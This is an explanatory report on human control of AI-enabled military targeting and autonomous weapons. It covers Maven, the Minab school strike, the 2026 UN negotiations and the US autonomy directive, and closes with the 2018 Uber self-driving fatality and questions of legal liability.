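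Someone must also decide in advance what the machine does when the link fails. The former fighter pilot in Technology and Society describes how the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield, much as a robotaxi pulls over. For a small attack drone, abandoning the attack usually means losing the drone and leaving the target intact. If an enemy learned that jamming makes such drones abandon their attacks, a jammer would also be enough to protect against them. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let the drone continue its attack.

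There is little reliable public evidence about how autonomous Ukrainian drones are. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian developer says automatic targeting can capture less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Ukrainian companies Livingstone interviewed all said they leave the final strike decision to a person, but they were describing their own products, and soldiers may use them differently. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new restrictions, states that armies are already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The companies and the campaign could both be right if the campaign counts drones that the companies would describe as merely guided.

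### Software that proposes targets

Some of the most widely used military AI is targeting software, which combines satellite images, intelligence records and other data to suggest what to attack but does not control weapons. The US military's main program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Maven includes the AI model Claude, according to Defense One (2026).

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not attack targets itself. A person approves each target, and someone else launches the aircraft or missile. If engineers connected the same software to a launcher and removed the approval step, the result would be an autonomous weapon. Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons may therefore not cover Maven, no matter how little time its users spend on each approval.

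In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, by the White House's count. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March video that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. He said at an April briefing that humans are always in the loop, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Cooper did not say in either statement how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how often they refused one.

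The best-known account of how Israel selects targets in Gaza comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 interviewed anonymously in April 2024. They described Lavender, a program that scored Palestinians on how likely they were to be militants, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. If that description is accurate, the check did not test the software's conclusion that the person was likely to be a militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check information, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Stop Killer Robots cites the magazine's report as evidence that military AI has contributed to serious civilian harm.

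### The school in Minab

In the first hour of the Iran war, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives a death toll of at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren, though other counts are higher.

The US government has acknowledged little about the strike. In May, Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Members of Congress called for the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late September. That month, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States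 carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (AsiaOne, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

Most explanations of how the school strike happened come from anonymous sources. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that early findings suggested the US had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance at the site, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Bloomberg found that US databases still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S.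 Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

These accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, but they suggest that haste was not the only problem, since the outdated record could also have misled a careful reviewer. Similar mistakes happened before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, after planners relied on faulty maps and reviewers missed the error. Crootof (2026) counts Minab among a series of preventable American strikes, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people.

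The military has responded by using more software. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since Minab. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. A flag would help a hurried officer a great deal, but the officer might also take the absence of a flag as proof that someone had checked.

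Some evidence counts against the assumption that AI makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of AI in US strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI, with no sign that the technology had reduced the harm. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because many other things about a military campaign can change at the same time.

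### Sixty targets in ten minutes

Suppose software proposes 60 targets and one operator has ten minutes to approve or reject them, which leaves 10 seconds for each. The law of war requires an attacker to make several checks, and most of them need information the operator could not gather in that time.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Possible in 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a military target? | Reading the record and looking at a picture | Yes, if the record is correct |
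| Is the record still correct? | Comparing new images with old ones, checking other sources | Only if someone or something has already flagged a problem |
| Are civilians there now? | Watching recent or live video | Perhaps, if the video is on the screen and the people are in the open |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Estimating the harm and weighing it against the military advantage | No, though the operator could accept someone else's estimate |
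| Would another weapon or another time reduce the harm? | Comparing the alternatives | No |

The operator does not have to divide the time evenly. Approving 55 apparently easy targets in 5 seconds each would leave 65 seconds for each of the other five. This works only if the operator can tell which five are doubtful. A school that the database lists as a military base would look like one of the easy targets.

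Another solution is to use more reviewers. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person needs ten hours to review 60 targets, while 60 people can review them in ten minutes. The pace of a campaign therefore doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. That is one target every 86 seconds. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could have had nearly 29 minutes of one person's time.

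The figure of 20 comes from a demonstration CSET describes, in which a team of that size used Maven to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets for Iran, and planners may well have approved many of those targets before the war began. But the comparison shows how using fewer people can reduce scrutiny. Software presumably now does some of the 2,000 people's work better, though some of them might have noticed the new walls.

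### Is approval real control?

Many critics think that approval at this speed is control in name only. A writer in The Jerusalem Post accepts that a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is in control, but calls the soldier's role more symbolic than real when there are 50 or 100. Experts interviewed for Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* say human oversight is shrinking to a rubber stamp. Former officials quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) think the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Hawley saw a similar problem much earlier in air defence. The US military required "positive human control" of air defence systems without clearly defining it, and in his experience a "warm body" at the control station often satisfied the requirement.

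The number of machines is only part of the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a full minute to consider a single target, but they also needed information that did not depend on the computer's classification, and a reason to doubt that classification. Human approval is a useful check on the machine if the person can find out that it is wrong and has time to act. A soldier supervising 50 drones that rarely attack might be able to do this more often than one supervising five drones that attack constantly.

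In reply to the critics, the former fighter pilot in Technology and Society argues that the most meaningful control over an offensive weapon is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. Planners may spend days or weeks on a fixed target and consult lawyers, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to redirect a weapon. On this view, a commander who limits a weapon to a certain area, period and type of target has exercised real control, even if nobody can intervene later.

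The Tornado inquiry gives this reply some support. Its members thought that the classification criteria should have been much tighter, based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Someone could have tightened them calmly before the war, and that would probably have protected the Tornado better than telling the Patriot crew to be more alert. Minab counts against the reply if the anonymous accounts are right, because the target was a fixed building, which planners can study at leisure, and the control exercised beforehand still failed.

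How well limits work also depends on the place. Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may suit the open ocean or the high sky but not a street where civilians move unpredictably. His own experience shows that human judgement can fail too. In a 2009 firefight his snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all agreed, he gave permission to fire, and two of his own men were wounded. The F/A-18 was lost in a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, which suggests that autonomous weapons may not always suit the sky either.

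### Civilians arrive after launch

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to spend up to 30 minutes searching one square kilometre for rocket launchers. Surveillance shows no civilians in the area or within 500 metres of it. Five minutes after launch, a minibus full of families drives in and stops beside a rocket launcher.

The commander approved the attack carefully and on correct information, but the scene has since changed. More time to think before launch would have helped only if the commander had used it to predict the minibus. An operator who had to approve the strike itself could refuse, if the link still worked, the minibus was visible on the screen and the operator did not have 59 other targets to review.

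The limits set beforehand protect everyone outside the square kilometre and everyone who arrives after the 30 minutes are up. The limit on target type should stop the weapon from attacking the minibus, but it doesn't stop the weapon from attacking the launcher next to it unless the weapon can also detect civilians nearby and hold fire.

The time limit is the easiest to check with numbers. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about six minutes to cover the 500 metres, so a five-minute search would end before they arrived. A car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in 36 seconds, so for almost all of a 30-minute search the commander is relying on a forecast that nobody will drive in. That forecast may be very good on the open sea, but on a road outside a village it is a guess. A commander who knows this could shorten the search, choose a different area or wait.

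The Jerusalem Post's writer wants humans to set the weapon's limits and to be able to abort its mission. Aborting would save the families if someone noticed them in time, but there may be only seconds to act, as there were for the officer whom a board blamed for failing to abort a Patriot missile. A commander could instead require the weapon to get fresh approval just before it strikes and to call off the attack if it cannot. The enemy could then protect the rocket launcher by jamming the link, and rockets fired from it might kill civilians somewhere else.

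## How much human control do the rules for autonomous weapons require?

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search for rocket launchers must obey the law of war. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so no rule specifies whether a person must approve the strike or be able to call it off. Governments have discussed such a rule at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years. In September 2026 an expert group agreed that lawful use of these weapons requires "control and human judgment", but its members interpret the phrase in very different ways.

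### A forum where one country can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The restrictions are in separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each country chooses which to accept. The Convention has 128 parties, according to the legal news service JURIST, and they decide by consensus. A country that dislikes a planned protocol could decline to join it, but the consensus rule also allows it to stop all the others from negotiating one under the Convention.

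The expert group that does the preparatory work must also decide by consensus. Its mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to agree on what the rules might contain before anyone decided whether they would be binding.

Deciding by consensus favors countries that are content with the present law, because they lose little if the talks collapse. Countries that want new rules need the group to agree on a text, so they have a reason to accept weaker wording.

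### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked for two and a half years from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) keeps the three tasks and applies to weapons and technology "operating together" that can perform them "in a way that results in loss of life".

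A few hours before the group adopted the new definition, In den Bosch said he understood it to cover systems based on what they can do, not what their designers intended them to do, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, Patriot would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew runs it in semi-automatic mode, because it also has an automatic mode.

He also explained how specific a human's choice of target must be. The people planning an attack have selected the targets if they picked out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. If they only described a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system selects the targets and counts as autonomous. A missile sent to find any tank in a valley would therefore be autonomous, while one sent after three particular tanks that a scout had reported there would probably not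 be.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that "operating together" may cover too much. A weather station that supplies data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might still operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, in a combination that can change with each attack. Sari thinks countries might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon under that wording. In den Bosch, however, maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, targeting software such as Maven could count as part of an autonomous weapon once someone connected it to a launcher that fires by itself.

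### Where to put the word "human"

In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

The change was deliberate. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, records Israel's objection that the older phrase could suggest continuous human control while the weapon is operating. Israel considers that people can also exercise judgement when designing a weapon, planning a mission and deciding to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom added that human controls are only some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, and that the judgement must remain human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted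 the new because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to attach "human" to both words.

The table compares the December draft with what is known of the September outcome. Some entries in the last column come from the debate or from press reports about the final day.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
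| Link between weapon and technology | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Human assessment | A human should assess the legal obligations | Negotiators removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified |
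| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | Negotiators removed a provision on ethical considerations |
| Predictability | Users should be able to anticipate and control the effects | Negotiators removed wording that systems must be "predictable" and "reliable" |
| Scale | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The chair's proposal that week left out the number of engagements |
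| Mission parameters | The system should not be able to change them significantly without a human | A provision on this was still in the text on the last day |

The wording in the third row affects which law applies. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the text to acknowledge that human rights law, as well as the law of war, can apply to autonomous weapons. Israel wanted it to mention only the law of war. The United States proposed "international law applicable in armed conflict", which the United Kingdom and Canada supported. In den Bosch used the same words when he later summarised the adopted report.

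Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures are obligations. The December draft says only that states "should" ensure human judgement and control through them. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" in the September proposal would turn essential safeguards into options. Responding to those who wanted looser wording, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said that every measure is a necessary minimum, although the details will vary from case to case. Canada did not consider the measures to be existing obligations, or think that a state must fulfil all of them together.

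### The last day of the talks

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that US and Russian diplomats had spent the last 15 hours of the negotiations removing safeguards from the text. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) both summarise the story. The delegations met behind closed doors, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten legal experts there, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and rewrote the text faster than small delegations could respond. They removed three things:

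- the wording that required weapons to operate predictably and reliably
- the provision on ethical considerations
- the requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack

The Post relied on three anonymous sources and on documents its reporters had seen. Neither government answered its questions. Austria had already made a similar complaint on the record, without naming anyone. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the group adopted its report. In it, the Austrian delegate regretted that "important paragraphs" were gone and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still called the result a solid basis and asked for treaty negotiations to begin.

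Losing the word "predictable" may matter less than it seems. The December draft also lacked the word, but it prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. In den Bosch said the final report still requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The lost review of targets is harder to replace, because a commander can anticipate that a missile will destroy a building without anyone having checked whether the building is a school.

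Turkey accepted the report only on certain conditions, which its delegate read out before the group adopted the report. Turkey does not consider "control and human judgment" a new legal standard, and does not think it requires constant direct human control. It takes "must" in the text to restate duties that each country already has. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

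Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting and hoped that the parties would endorse it. Its delegate called human control an important way to ensure that weapons comply with the law, but thought each state should decide what form the control takes. Austria supported the same text, but it wants a treaty to prevent a "myriad of national approaches".

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch agrees with Austria that the text is weaker than it should have been but good enough to start negotiations.

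### Two more years without a decision on binding rules

The Convention's parties met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what the expert group should do next. Seven countries from several regions had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also to produce a draft protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

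The meeting overran and ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and that the parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The timetable is close to the one Peru's ambassador suggested, but supporters of a treaty lost the word "protocol", which would have committed the group to drafting binding law.

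About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from one of the supporting countries found the outcome disappointing but thought it could have been much worse, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

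The supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention. Countries did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the Convention had produced too little. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way could be much stricter, but it would probably not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

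### Approval, veto or limits set beforehand

Delegates who all favour human control may have three different rules in mind. The rule could require a person to approve each attack, to supervise the weapon with the power to stop it, or only to set limits before launch, after which the weapon operates on its own.

*Approval of each attack* would protect people most directly, but requiring it would ban autonomous weapons altogether, because a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous by the group's definition. The provision on reviewing AI-identified targets came closest to this rule, but it was dropped on the last day. On 3 December, the ICRC renewed its call for a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Under that ban, a weapon could still search for a tank by itself, but not for a soldier.

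A *veto* requires someone to watch the weapon and be able to reach it. During the September session, delegates considered wording under which humans would remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The earlier December draft asked for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate themselves, so a timer could be enough without a veto.

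*Limits set beforehand* have the widest support, and not only from countries that are wary of new rules. Canada accepts that control can be indirect and take place before an attack, and Israel and Turkey take similar positions. The ICRC, which calls for "meaningful human control", told the group that the law of war requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

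For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC and Israel disagree less about the type of control than about how strict the limits must be and whether they are compulsory. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would rule out a house, which is a military target only while soldiers are using it and may be an ordinary home again by the time the weapon arrives.

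The three rules can lead to different results for the same weapon. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one to destroy air-defence radars in a valley. After 25 minutes it detects a vehicle of the right type, parked between two blocks of flats.

If an operator must approve the attack, the munition sends a picture and waits. The operator sees the flats and either refuses or tells the munition to follow the vehicle until it drives away from them. If the enemy is jamming the link, no approval can arrive, so the munition doesn't attack the radar.

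If the operator has only a veto, the munition might signal that it will dive in 15 seconds unless someone stops it. An operator who is watching can still save the people in the flats, but one who is busy with another drone may not. If the link fails, the munition does what engineers programmed it to do in that case. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can protect the radar by jamming, just as under the approval rule. If it continues, jamming the link removes the veto. A rule that requires a veto therefore also needs to specify what the munition does when nobody responds.

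If the commander set limits beforehand, the link makes no difference. If those limits excluded built-up areas, the munition ignores the vehicle and the flats are protected, but if they allowed strikes anywhere in the valley, the munition dives. The residents' survival may therefore depend on whether anyone considered, before launch, where a radar crew might park.

Tight limits also reduce the risk that the munition attacks the wrong thing. Suppose it mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle in 2% of encounters, independently each time. If 50 lorries come into view during the search, the chance that it mistakes at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If a smaller area and a shorter search reduce the number to 10, the chance falls to about 18%. Each munition can dive only once, but 20 launched together could make the same mistake 20 times, which is a reason to limit the number of engagements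 as well.

### Why require control, and why some states resist new rules

The legal case for human control begins with the judgements that the law of war requires. The United Kingdom reminded the group that an attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The December draft affirms that these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A person must therefore make the judgement, and it is worth little unless that person can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. Panama added that human control helps to establish who is legally responsible for a violation, a question that arises even when a commander has set careful limits.

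The ethical case for human control applies however well the machine performs. The ICRC holds that machines should not decide who lives or dies. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council much the same. On this view, someone should at least consider a person's life before taking it, which a machine does not do when it matches a body to a stored pattern. The December draft appeals to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", an old formula in the law of war for cases that no treaty covers.

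One objection to the ethical argument is that soldiers have always killed people they never considered individually, for example with artillery, although an artillery crew does at least choose where the shells will land. Another is that a person in danger might well prefer whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes. Supporters of the argument have to accept that their rule could sometimes lead to more deaths, or argue that machines will not make fewer mistakes. A ban on targeting people also makes a distinction that the victims might not recognise, because the radar vehicle in the valley has a crew.

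The practical reasons for human control come from experience with automated weapons. People trust these systems too readily and struggle to take over from them, so the December draft called for states to test the weapons realistically, train operators and counter automation bias. But the best practical argument against strict control also comes from experience. A person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile.

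Russia and the United States argue that the existing law of war is adequate for autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States prefers voluntary norms.

Their argument has some force. An autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal to use where civilians are present, and a commander who launches it there is breaking the law. The December draft itself affirms that the law applies "regardless of the technology used", and a treaty that only repeated this would add nothing to existing law.

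But general duties leave a lot to interpretation. Drivers have a general duty to drive carefully, but countries still set speed limits because people disagree about what is careful and a number is easier to enforce. Similarly, the Convention's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, although the law of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36 made a similar point to the expert group. It said that "human judgement and control" is shorthand and gets its substance only from specific obligations about the weapon and where people use it.

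The measures in the drafts are less specific than a speed limit, though. The ICRC defended them by pointing out that they set no maximum area or duration. That answers the complaint that they are too rigid, because a commander could still allow a longer search on the open sea than near a village. But one commander could also allow a five-minute search over a village and another a five-hour search over the same village, and both would comply.

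### The American directive

The United States has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, since 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack or be able to stop it. In a 2018 working paper for the UN expert group, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation.

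The directive sorts weapons by what the human does. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are in this category. An *autonomous* weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

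The loitering munition could belong to any of these categories. If the operator selects the radar on a screen, the munition is semi-autonomous. If the munition selects the radar itself, it is operator-supervised when the operator can stop the dive and autonomous when nobody can. The UN group's new test is whether personnel have themselves determined a specific group of targets. It distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the American directive.

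The main effect of classifying a weapon as autonomous is that it usually needs a senior review. Three high-ranking officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and that tests have shown the weapon will work as intended. Semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles do not need this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for an urgent military need. The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon, so an autonomous version of the loitering munition would be allowed if it passed the review.

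Pentagon policy has nevertheless been stricter in some respects than what American diplomats would accept in Geneva. Yu cites the Post's observation that the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to ones the United States helped remove from the UN text. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules when it wants to preserve a military advantage. A government may accept a constraint in its own policy that it would refuse in a treaty, because it can change its policy whenever it likes.

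The Pentagon is now revising its directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave it 90 days to do so, which put the deadline in September at the latest. In late September the Pentagon had still not published a new version. Even if the revision keeps the reference to human judgement, it could make other significant changes, such as exempting more weapons from senior review.

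### A limit written into a contract

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon but declined to let it use the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

Human Rights Watch took this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. That may be right, but the refusal alone doesn't prove it, because a government with no plan to build such weapons might still object to a supplier deciding which weapons it may have.

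The war against Iran began the next day, and the US military used Claude to help identify targets. Anthropic's condition on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented this use, because people still approved the targets.

A company can set a limit by contract much faster than 128 countries can agree on one, and it can be more specific than a treaty about what its software is fit to do. But the limit covers only that company's products. The Pentagon could buy another model from a supplier that sets no such condition, and civilians in the path of a strike have no rights under the contract.

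## Who is liable when a supervised or driverless vehicle causes harm?

A pedestrian hurt in a car crash usually has a legal claim against someone, and the state may also seek to punish someone. Criminal guilt means that a court convicts a person or company of an offence, which requires strong proof and usually some degree of fault. Civil compensation is money the injured person can claim from whoever was careless or is otherwise legally responsible. Product liability, a part of civil law, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Regulatory penalties are fines and restrictions that an authority imposes on companies that break its rules.

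After an ordinary crash, a careless driver may face both a prosecution and a claim for compensation. When software was driving, the prosecution and the claim can be brought against different people, or against nobody.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Software had been driving the car for about 19 minutes. The only person inside was Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver whose job was to supervise the software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's sensor data and from a camera facing the driver.

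| Seconds before impact | The software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
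| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

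Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the car gave no signal that it was waiting. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

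The pause probably made a large difference. When it began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres a second) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked immediately, but much more slowly.

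Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched that system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but independent track tests also found that the system could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

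### What Vasquez and Uber each did wrong

Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

She first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity at that time. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide between these accounts.

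The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against driver complacency. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

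Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. About five months before the crash, it cut this to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but Uber rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. So when managers left each driver alone in the car, they knew that some drivers were using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez.

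### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not the company

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to the original office.

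That office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame.

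One can only guess at Polk's reasoning. To convict a company, prosecutors generally have to tie the offence to particular people who acted for it and were sufficiently at fault. At Uber, different people may have designed the braking pause, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second driver and left the recordings unwatched. Vasquez's glance at the console, which was on video, was easier to blame than any one of these decisions. Polk also wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB published its criticism of Uber's safety culture.

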